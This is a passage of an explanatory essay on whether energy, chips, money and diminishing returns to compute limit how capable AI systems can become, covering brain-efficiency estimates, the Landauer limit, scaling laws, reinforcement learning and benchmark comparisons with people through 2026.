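1. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, and each second of brain activity took more than eight hours to compute.
2. A mouse brain has about ten times that many neurons, and a human brain about 1,000 times as many as a mouse's. Simulating a human brain would therefore take 2.7 gigawatts (GW), while a real one uses 12 watts by their figure.
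3. From this, they estimate that brains are 9 × 10^8 times as energy-efficient as computers.
4. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain. Multiplying by 30,000 raises the ratio to 2.7 × 10^13.

They then put this ratio into an equation for the power a superintelligence would need:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

- E_brain is the power of one brain, 12 watts.
- f is how many times more efficient a brain is than a computer, 2.7 × 10^13.
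- G is the number of people the machine has to outdo.
- s is the margin by which it has to outdo them. Stiefel and Coggan use 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

To outdo just one person, the machine would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States and about 50 times humanity's total rate of energy use. To outdo all eight billion people, it would need 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's total output.

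A preprint of *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* compares the machine with only eight million people, on the assumption that 1% of humanity plans and coordinates what the species does and spends 10% of its time on it. The preprint also estimates that a machine that had to outdo just one person, using a method that needs a thousandth of the energy of biological simulation, would still need about 10^13 watts, eight times US generating capacity.

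Step 3 contains an arithmetic error, since 2.7 GW divided by 12 watts is 2.25 × 10^8. Correcting it makes every result in the journal article four times smaller, but the machine would still need too much power. Stiefel and Coggan don't rule out superintelligence in principle, but they think it would need a different technology, perhaps one that computes with large organic molecules as cells do.

### Whether thinking costs as much as simulating a brain

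Almost all of the result comes from f, which measures the energy needed to simulate brain tissue. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy a brain's biology, but they argue that it must do the same amount of computation and that clever programs can't provide "shortcuts". They compare this to a car and an ox, which are very different but do the same work to pull a cart a given distance.

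The analogy fails because the computation a task takes depends on the method. For example, a computer could sort a million names by comparing every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. Sorting small groups and then merging them produces the same list with about 20 million comparisons. Sandberg made a similar objection to Krauss's estimate.

The resources needed to simulate a system are also a poor measure of how much computation the system does. A program that calculated the voltage in every transistor of a pocket calculator would use far more energy than the calculator, even though a second calculator could do the same arithmetic with as little energy as the first.

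Something similar seems to have happened in the Blue Brain simulation, which ran at about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for eight hours to produce one second of activity in 10 million neurons. At that rate, simulating a human brain in real time would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s. Even if each FLOP used only the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, a brain's 20 watts would supply only about a sixtieth of the power required. Unless brains compute in a way that avoids this minimum, much of the simulation's work must go into describing the tissue in numbers.

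Stiefel and Coggan would reply that the biological detail matters. They note that proteins and genes inside each neuron also process information, and say that highly simplified model neurons "will certainly not suffice". Nobody has shown which details a mind needs, so they could be right that some of this processing is essential. But their calculation holds only if nearly all of the detail is essential and there is no way to get the same result with less computation.

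Replacing their f with the previous section's estimates of brain computing changes the answer greatly. This table assumes Nvidia B200 chips at 2,000 watts each, including cooling, and keeps the margin of three.

| Power to match one brain | To outdo one person | To outdo 8 million people | To outdo 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 W (10^13 FLOP/s) | 24 W | 0.19 GW | 190 GW |
| 800 W (10^15 FLOP/s) | 2.4 kW | 19 GW | 19,000 GW |
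| 80 kW (10^17 FLOP/s) | 240 kW | 1,900 GW | 1.9 million GW |
| Stiefel and Coggan's figure | 970,000 GW | 7.8 × 10^12 GW | 7.8 × 10^15 GW |

On Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain, a machine with three times one person's computation would use about as much power as an electric kettle. On the same estimate, exceeding the combined computation of all humans would take roughly as much power as humanity uses for all purposes, far more than the 1,200 GW or so that the United States can generate.

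The comparison with eight billion people also sets a higher bar than most definitions of superintelligence. Even Genewein and colleagues, who use a demanding definition, compare the machine with only tens of thousands of experts. Matching 50,000 experts at ten times their speed would take 400 megawatts at 800 watts per brain, less than half the capacity of Colossus 2. But this only compares amounts of computation, and a machine with three times a person's computation might be only slightly more intelligent, or no more intelligent.

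### The least energy a computation can use

Physics does set a minimum energy for one operation, the erasure of information. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to become more disordered to make up for this, so the computer has to release heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

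E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, the Landauer limit is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

An ideal computer running on one watt could therefore erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits a second.

Real chips use far more energy than the limit. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, gives about 10^-17 joules for switching a transistor, which is about 3,500 times the limit. A whole chip is even further from the limit because it also has to move numbers around. A B200 uses about 8 × 10^-13 joules per operation, including cooling. If each of the 256 or so single-bit steps in a 16-bit multiplication erased one bit, the minimum would be about 7 × 10^-19 joules. By this measure, the chip uses about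 a million times the minimum.

Brains also use far more energy per operation than the limit, though how much more depends on what counts as an operation. Takahashi assumes 10^16 calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10^-15 joules each, which is about 350,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Carlsmith's count of 10^13 to 10^15 signals crossing synapses each second, on 20 watts, puts the energy per signal at 7 million to 700 million times that minimum. These ratios overstate the brain's inefficiency if each signal does work that would take a digital computer many bits.

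A computer could avoid the limit by never erasing information. Such reversible computers are possible in theory, but Stiefel and Coggan doubt they could run fast enough to be useful, and Takahashi is unsure when they will be available.

Physics sets other limits too, and they are even further from human level.

- Energy limits speed. By a theorem of quantum mechanics, one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, even if all its mass were available as energy. High estimates for the brain are around 10^21.
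- Size and energy limit memory. An object with the mass and volume of a brain could hold at most about 3 × 10^42 bits, while a brain's synapses seem to store about 10^15.
- The speed of light limits how quickly distant parts of a machine can work together. Takahashi points out that copies in different places also have to wait for messages before they can agree on what to do. But light is about 2.5 million times as fast as the fastest nerve signals.
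- A machine has to get rid of its heat, which limits how tightly engineers can pack its parts. They can spread the parts out, at the cost of longer delays.

These limits are unrelated to human intelligence because they follow from constants such as the speed of light. The size and power of the human brain depend on the food supply and anatomy of one ape species.

### Cannell's claim that brains are already efficient

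The Landauer limit may be too low to be a useful target. Jacob Cannell argued in a LessWrong essay, *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022), that brains are close to the limits that practical machines face. If he is right, most of the possible improvement will be over by the time chips match the brain's efficiency, but they could keep improving for decades after that if he is wrong by a factor of a million.

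He points out that heat sometimes flips a bit by accident, and that the chance of this falls exponentially as the energy used to hold the bit rises. Keeping the chance below one in 10^15 takes about 35 × k × T, or 50 times the Landauer limit. He also argues that electrical signals need more energy the further they travel, and that much of any brain-like machine's energy must go into its wiring. A synapse also combines signals in a way that would take a digital chip many steps to reproduce. For these reasons, he finds little room to improve on the brain's 20 watts.

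In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil disputed Cannell's argument about wiring. DaemonicSigil argued that physics sets no minimum energy for carrying a bit over each nanometre, so the losses in ordinary wires reflect how people build them. Light in a glass fibre can travel for kilometres with little loss. Cannell accepts that light is better over long distances but thinks optical parts are too bulky for the dense, short connections inside a chip. So they disagree partly about what physics allows and partly about what anyone could manufacture.

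Other critics granted that brains are efficient but denied that this would prevent machines from surpassing people. A company that wants the first machine of human ability can pay for more electricity. Cannell expects early systems to run on inefficient supercomputers, but he argues that a machine 10,000 times less efficient than a brain couldn't compete with human workers. But such a machine would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so it could compete with any worker who costs more. Electricity for a machine that draws 800 watts would cost 8 cents an hour.

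Cannell also thinks that a large data centre would allow more copies of a mind rather than a faster one. If a brain-sized network needs about 1,000 chips just to store its connections, those chips have enough calculating power to run about 1,000 copies of the same mind, but they can't read their memories fast enough to run one copy much faster than a brain. This would favour collective superintelligence over speed superintelligence, at least until engineers build chips that store and process information in the same place, as brains do.

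If brains are near the practical limit, better hardware can't make machines much more efficient than people, and machines with equally good algorithms could outperform people only by using more energy. They already use far more. Cannell's main target is therefore the idea that an AI could go from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours, which he argues against in a follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*.

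### Dettmers and Fu on whether chips can keep improving

AI may also stop improving because chips stop improving. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for making AI models run on less hardware, argued this in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He starts with the delay in moving numbers from memory to the processor. Smaller transistors make calculation more efficient but do much less to shorten that delay, so adding calculating power brings little benefit.

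Dettmers thinks graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on gains they can make only once, such as faster memory, circuits built for the arithmetic of neural networks, and less precise numbers. Manufacturers have already gone from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit, and he sees little benefit in going below 4 bits. He expects improvements to how chips work together in racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

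He combines this with the general claim that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. While chips were getting exponentially better, AI developers could keep improving their models at a roughly steady cost. Once chips stop improving, the cost has to grow exponentially. He therefore estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice president at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' computing power, and inference often uses less than 10%. He also argues that the models of 2025 are a poor guide to what new hardware can do, because developers trained them on older chips. Clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips had not yet affected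 those models.

Fu agrees that chips face constraints, so his case depends on how much unused capacity remains. NVIDIA reports in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* that it trains a large Llama 3 model 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. If developers also raised the share of their chips' capacity they use from 20% to 40%, the combined gain would be almost fourfold. Even using all of that capacity would raise the gain only to 9.5-fold. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a 9.5-fold gain would cover about 20 months of growth. Fu's argument is a good reason to expect more progress, but the savings he describes are also one-off gains.

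Dettmers's claim about GPUs looks too strong, at least for energy. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, could do about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 300 watts, and the B200, about seven years later, can do about 2,500 trillion on 1,000 watts. The B200 does six times as many operations per watt at the same precision, even though the V100 already had fast memory and circuits built for neural networks. But that is only about 30% more a year, far slower than the growth in training runs, so developers have needed many more chips as well as better ones.

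The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) brought the two together in January. They still disagreed about the hardware, but both thought AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were already very useful. Dettmers said people should use agents or be left behind. He objects to the idea of AGI, which he defines as including physical work, and to the idea that a superintelligence could improve itself without limit. He thinks it would face the same rising costs as everyone else. If so, it would improve slowly but could still pass human level.

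Dettmers also argues that human intelligence has reached its physical limit because a pregnant woman couldn't get enough energy to support a fetus with a larger brain. Even if that is true, the limit comes from how much food a person can digest, so it doesn't apply to a data centre, which can connect to another power station.

### Power, memory chips and money in 2026

Power stations and grid connections take time to build, however. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It projected 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, a little under 3%. These figures cover all data centres, most of which did work other than AI in 2024.

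Construction in 2026 suggests the projection may be too low. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, counted 60 GW of data centres under construction late in the year and expected 50 GW of new capacity in 2027. Running at 70% of capacity, the data centres under construction would use about 370 terawatt-hours a year, which is most of the increase the agency projected between 2024 and 2030. Some of those projects will probably be late or never open.

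The world has enough electricity for this, but a data centre needs a lot of it in one place. Developers can wait years for a grid connection, and the agency estimated that such problems put about 20% of planned projects at risk of delay. Some companies have installed their own gas turbines to avoid the wait. Politics can also delay construction. SemiAnalysis considers a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to US construction plans.

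Chip factories also take years to build. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory. By late 2025, the South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix had sold all the memory it expected to make in 2026. In December 2025, its American rival Micron said it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand to supply larger customers. Machines compare worst with brains on memory, so this shortage may matter more than a shortage of processing power.

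Money will probably limit growth before the end of the decade. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. If that spending grew 2.5-fold each year, the past rate for AI hardware, they would spend about $39 trillion in 2030, around a third of the world's current economic output. They can't spend that much, so their spending has to grow more slowly.

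Epoch AI considered these constraints together in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) and concluded that developers could probably carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, about 5,000 times the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model. Power was the tightest constraint, and the supply of chips would allow a run several times larger. The estimate covers technical feasibility, so a company would still have to be willing to pay for the run.

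The argument between Dettmers and Fu matters because such a run would be so large. It would take about 20 million B200 chips, working at 40% of their maximum for four months, and 40 GW of power. If chips kept becoming 30% more efficient each year from 2024 to 2030, the run would need about 8 GW. In 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 GW.

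### Limits that cap and limits that delay

Most of these constraints, such as a permit freeze or a shortage of memory, would delay more intelligent machines without preventing them. If the computation in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it takes five years to grow a thousandfold. If spending stopped growing but the computation a dollar buys kept increasing at its historical rate of about 1.5 times a year, the same growth would take 17 years. Better algorithms would shorten the delay.

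The Landauer limit permanently caps how much ordinary computers can compute with a fixed supply of power, but the cap is extremely high. If every floating-point operation used the minimum of 7 × 10^-19 joules, the generating capacity of the United States could support about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP/s, enough to match more than a thousand trillion brains on Carlsmith's central estimate. If Cannell is right, practical machines will fall far short of that, but even at the brain's efficiency, the same power would run 60 billion brains.

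Energy could still limit machine intelligence if extra computation added very little to it. At present efficiency, a thousand times the computation that the 60 GW under construction can supply would take 60,000 GW, about three times humanity's total rate of energy use. Better chips and algorithms could meet part of that need, but developers could not keep multiplying their power supply by a thousand for each small improvement.

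## How much ability extra compute buys

How capable machines can become with the available chips and power depends on how steeply ability rises with compute. The longest record of measurements comes from board games, where a machine's ability can be scored clearly and compared directly with a person's.

### Chess, Go and Hex

Chess players have Elo ratings, which go up when they win and down when they lose. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of their games, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 400 points above should win about 91%.

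*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, when the computing power they used grew about 100 million-fold. It also collects records for Go and three practical uses of computers.

| Field | Change with ten times the computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points higher | 31 observations |
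| Go | 246 Elo points higher | 104 observations |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 22 observations |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points higher on a 100-point scale | 5 systems |
| Oil exploration | Drilling success rises by 43 percentage points, after allowing for wells getting harder to find | One company |

The protein and oil results are weak. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because of sparse or suspicious data. The chess result is much better supported and is close to the 200 points per tenfold increase that Deep Blue's designers assumed when planning the hardware to beat Garry Kasparov.

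In each of the five fields, equal gains in performance required multiplying compute by the same factor. A chess program that gained 242 points by going from one processor to ten would need 100 processors to gain another 242, and 1,000 to gain 242 more.

Chess programs surpassed the best human players even though each tenfold increase in compute added only 242 rating points. At that rate, going from a good club player's 1,800 to Magnus Carlsen's record of 2,882 would take about 30,000 times as much compute. Going from there to 3,547, the rating of the best program by 2021, would take only another 560-fold increase. Recent programs' ratings come from games against other programs, so the comparison with Carlsen is approximate, but the trend doesn't seem to have changed at human level.

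Jones (2021) isolated the effect of compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, by training many programs from scratch with the same algorithm but different amounts of compute. Until the programs approached perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. Jones noticed that the odds are the same in a game where two people draw random numbers and the highest number wins. Someone who draws twice as many numbers wins two times out of three.

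Whether extra compute brings diminishing returns in board games depends on the scale. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, where strength is measured by the odds of winning. In Hex, doubling the compute doubles the odds, so strength grows in proportion to compute. In chess, ten times the compute only gives odds of about four to one. Returns therefore diminish in both games when measured in Elo, but only in chess when measured in odds.

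### Hardware and heuristics

The chess record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from hardware. Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 88% of the differences in chess performance, and 49% in Go. But chess programs improved over the same decades that computers got faster, so a statistical fit can easily attribute to hardware gains that came from better programs. Engineers have shown by experiment that extra computing improves results, as Thompson and colleagues point out, but this doesn't establish that it accounts for 88% of the gain in chess.

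They also cite a test that suggests a much larger role for programs. A modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did with vastly more hardware. Old programs also play much better on new machines, so hardware and programs both contribute, and the share of the improvement credited to each depends partly on which is changed first.

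Genewein and colleagues say that simply giving brute-force search more compute fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, so each move by either side multiplies the number of possible continuations by about 35. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. Checking every continuation, it would have seen only about seven moves ahead in that time, counting both players' moves.

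However, a program can skip many continuations. Once it has found one good reply to a bad move, it doesn't need to examine the others. In the best case, this roughly doubles the search depth, to about 14 moves. Reaching that depth by brute force would take about 100 billion times as much hardware. Modern programs also learn which moves are worth examining and how to judge a position without playing it out. Compute made chess programs superhuman only in combination with such methods, and premise 2 needs the same qualification outside chess.

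### The scaling law for language models

Researchers usually measure how badly a language model predicts text. Before each token (a word or piece of a word), the model gives every possible token a probability. Its error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of 2.30.

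Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of weights in the model.
- D is the number of tokens it was trained on.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.
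- A, B, α and β are fitted numbers that determine how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks.

A formula of this kind is called a scaling law. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the fit by reconstructing 240 of the results from the colours of dots in a published chart. They found that the original numbers didn't fit the data well, because the fitting program had stopped too early and the published figures had been rounded too much. Their corrected version is

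L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Training a model with N weights on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that N and D should grow at about the same rate, because their exponents are nearly equal. The best ratio for these models was about 20 tokens per weight.

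Hoffmann and colleagues used that ratio to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights. It outperformed Gopher, an older model four times its size, with about the same training compute, because Gopher was trained on too little text. By the corrected formula, a model with the right balance of weights and text could have matched Gopher's loss with half the compute.

### What a hundredfold increase does to the error

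Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times as many weights as Chinchilla on ten times as much text. The training run would use 100 times as much compute as Chinchilla's, or about 1.5 times as much as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

| | Chinchilla | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
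| Loss that no model can avoid | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.082 | 0.037 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.886 |

The total loss falls by only 4.4% because most of it is unavoidable. The avoidable part falls by 56%. Halving the avoidable part takes about 50 times the compute.

The philosopher Toby Ord gets a much more pessimistic figure in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He uses a scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020, in which loss falls with the 0.05 power of compute. Halving the loss then takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. The two figures differ so much mainly because Ord halves the whole loss. On the corrected formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's loss, because even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.817. Ord's figure is a fair description of the 2020 law but a poor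 measure of how far models are from the best possible prediction.

The size of the unavoidable part is uncertain, however. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69 rather than 1.82, a difference larger than the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. If the lower figure is right, models have more room to improve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers have reproduced the basic result. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further it is extended beyond the models used to fit it. The largest of those models had about 16 billion weights, so the calculation for 700 billion is only a rough guide.

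### Why lower error is not a measure of intelligence

A 4.4% fall in loss doesn't correspond to any particular rise in intelligence. Loss is averaged over every token, and most tokens have little to do with difficult thinking. In a mathematical proof, the one step that needs insight may take up ten tokens out of a thousand, so a model could get much better at such steps while its average loss hardly changed. A model could also lower its loss by learning more surnames, without getting better at difficult thinking.

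The same improvement can look tiny or enormous depending on how much text it is measured over. In the example above, the typical probability the model gives to the right next token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%. These gains multiply over a passage of 1,000 tokens, so the larger model gives the whole passage a probability about 10^38 times as high. Neither number shows whether the larger model can do anything useful that the smaller one couldn't.

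A steady improvement in accuracy can also cause a sudden improvement in results. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. This may be why people noticed such large differences between GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each of which used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. The scaling law predicted the loss well but didn't predict which abilities would appear.

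### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have put more of their compute into reinforcement learning and into letting the finished model reason for longer, which is called test-time compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. o1, released in 2024, was OpenAI's first model to rely heavily on both.

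Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published charts to compare the gains from extra test-time compute with those from extra reinforcement learning. On a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, 100 times as much test-time compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord saw a similar pattern in the later models o3 and GPT-5.

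One reason is that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. A model training on ordinary text gets a correction at every token, but a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then learns only whether its final answer was right gets at most one bit. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as training on ordinary text.

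Extra reinforcement learning was good value at first because developers had used so little of it. If it makes up 1% of the cost of training, using ten times as much raises the total by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as the initial training on text, using ten times as much makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. In November 2025, Ord thought companies were close to that point and might get another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before the cheap gains ran out. Genewein and colleagues report that, over the past year, later stages of training have begun to match and overtake the initial stage in compute.

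Ord also estimates that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He assumes that 1,000 times as much test-time compute is worth 100 times as much training. In Hex, however, Jones found that ten times the training replaced only about 15 times the test-time compute, so 100 times the training would replace about 225 times the test-time compute. With that figure, Ord's estimate falls to about 50,000 times as much reinforcement learning. That is still far too expensive, but the difference shows how rough such conversions are.

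Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with Ord that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already do. But it argues that the data on reinforcement learning are limited, and that developers have probably found much more efficient methods since o1 and o3. It also points out that reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks it couldn't have done before, however long it reasoned.

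If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of solving it at least once. Extra attempts help only if the chance of success on each one is above zero and there is a way to recognise the correct answer.

Ord concludes that test-time compute gives a model more time to solve a problem but doesn't make it more intelligent, and he worries that developers may be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence. But where answers can be checked, developers can turn extra thinking time into lasting ability by training the next model on the best answers the current one found by thinking for a long time. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, improved this way. Its network suggested promising moves, a search explored them and usually found a better move, and the network then learned to suggest that move immediately.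 The next search started from those improved suggestions.

The shift to these methods also meant that a better model did not always need a larger training run. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did better than GPT-4.5 on most tests, but Epoch AI estimated that it probably took less compute to train. GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, was a very large model trained mainly on text. Epoch AI's explanation is that reinforcement learning had become the better use of extra compute, but scaling it up takes time because developers have to create suitable problems and run many experiments. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI seems to have used a smaller model and given it more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thought compute still mattered and expected GPT-6 to use more of it.

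### Effective compute

Effective compute tries to account for better training methods, such as GPT-5's, which a count of FLOP leaves out. It grows roughly tenfold a year, the product of the factors that Genewein and colleagues give for cheaper computation (1.5), higher spending (2.5) and better algorithms (3). Researchers measure the improvement in algorithms by tracking how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. For example, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year.

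The factors multiply, so the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. Genewein and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year, which changes the division considerably.

| Source of growth | Share if algorithms improve 3× a year | Share if they improve 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips for the money | 17% | 13% |
| More spending on chips | 38% | 29% |
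| Better algorithms | 45% | 58% |

Chips account for between two-fifths and a little over half of recent growth, and most of that comes from buying more of them. The contributions of chips and algorithms overlap somewhat, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

Some algorithms also save more compute on larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares the transformer with an older network design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, so it would have been worth much less without large computers. The switch to transformers accounted for most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 that the paper could explain.

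The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has also fallen, by a factor of five to ten a year, according to another study by Gundlach's group, from 2025, that Genewein and colleagues cite. Part of the drop came from competition between companies. For models whose weights anyone can download, the group estimated that better algorithms made inference about three times as efficient each year. If better chips and algorithms together cut the cost of a task fourfold a year, work that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost about $240,000 in six years. This supports Epoch AI's reply to Ord, since an expensive way of getting an answer may not stay expensive. But falling costs don't help a developer whose next improvement always needs the most expensive run available.

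### Two readings of the same curve

Advocates of scaling take this record as evidence that the method works. Loss has fallen smoothly as compute has grown by many factors of ten, and models have gained abilities that nobody programmed into them. Ord accepts these facts but interprets them the opposite way. In Forethought's essay, he points out that computer scientists usually regard a method as hopeless if steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. He calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

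He adds that better algorithms don't change this pattern, because even if they cut the compute needed by a factor of three, each further improvement still takes the same multiple of compute. Gundlach's result on the transformer suggests that some algorithms do change it. Even if they didn't, a threefold saving repeated every year would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 59,000 in a decade. Lu argues similarly in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (2026) that the practical burden of diminishing returns depends on both the scaling law and how efficiently physical resources are turned into useful computation.

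Both sides expect roughly steady progress while effective compute grows tenfold a year, so steady progress can't settle the argument. They disagree more about what will happen when spending growth slows, as it must. If each tenfold increase in effective compute raises ability by the same amount, the size of the slowdown can be estimated. If spending levelled off while chips and algorithms kept improving at their current rates, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and ability would rise at about 62% of its previous speed. If algorithms stopped improving as well, that would fall to 17%. An optimist about scaling expects something like the first case, perhaps with AI systems speeding up the research. On Ord's reading, a sharper slowdown is more likely, because the gains that reinforcement learning can deliver with little compute would already have been made. In the Oxford Martin AI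 Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he also argues that sustaining the trend through longer reasoning requires the cost of each use to grow exponentially. The best answers would then be available only to those who could pay a great deal.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses diminishing returns to criticise the idea of an intelligence explosion, which I. J. Good described in 1965. He argues that exponential growth in hardware has typically produced only roughly linear gains in performance, and that good ideas get harder to find. For instance, keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

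Genewein and colleagues reply that if AI systems could do the research, a little over a year's growth in effective compute would be enough to run 18 times as many of them. But those systems would also need compute for their experiments, and some experiments can't be sped up. Thorstad's argument is a good reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, but a much weaker reason to think machines will stay below human level. Even linear progress will pass any fixed level if the inputs keep growing for long enough, as it passed human level in chess.

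Test scores make it hard to tell which reading is right. Most benchmarks stop at 100%, so progress on each one has to slow near the top. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes the resulting curve as S-shaped, steepest between about 20% and 80%. A commenter on *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* adds that researchers choose new tests that are hard but not impossible for models, then stop using them once models do well. The commenter thinks this would make the curves look much the same however fast AI was improving.

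A small improvement in a score may also have a large practical value. Cutting forecasting error by a third of a degree can matter a great deal to a farmer expecting frost. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, by a LessWrong user, suggests that a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The thousandfold increase in cost could then be worth paying even if it added only a few points to a benchmark score. Ord likewise allows that financial returns could grow much faster than the technical measures, which would let companies keep paying for larger runs. He also thinks there is room for a more efficient method, since people need far less text than present methods do, and a developer who found one could run it on all the hardware built for the old methods.

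## How machines compare with people in 2026

By the end of 2026, the best AI systems had matched or beaten people on several tests designed to be hard for machines. They had also solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for generations. But they still did some professional work badly, including parts of a mathematician's job.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is one of the most direct comparisons of AI with people. Players get a simple turn-based game with no stated goal, so they have to explore, work out the rules and then plan. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people who had never seen the games solved all 135 environments. The best AI model at the launch in March 2026 scored 0.37%.

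Those two figures are on different scales, because a model's score depends on how many actions it takes. For each level, the scorers take the second-best of ten first-time human players, divide that player's number of actions by the model's, and square the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%. One that takes fewer actions than the person still scores only 100%. Reasoning between actions doesn't lower the score, however long it lasts.

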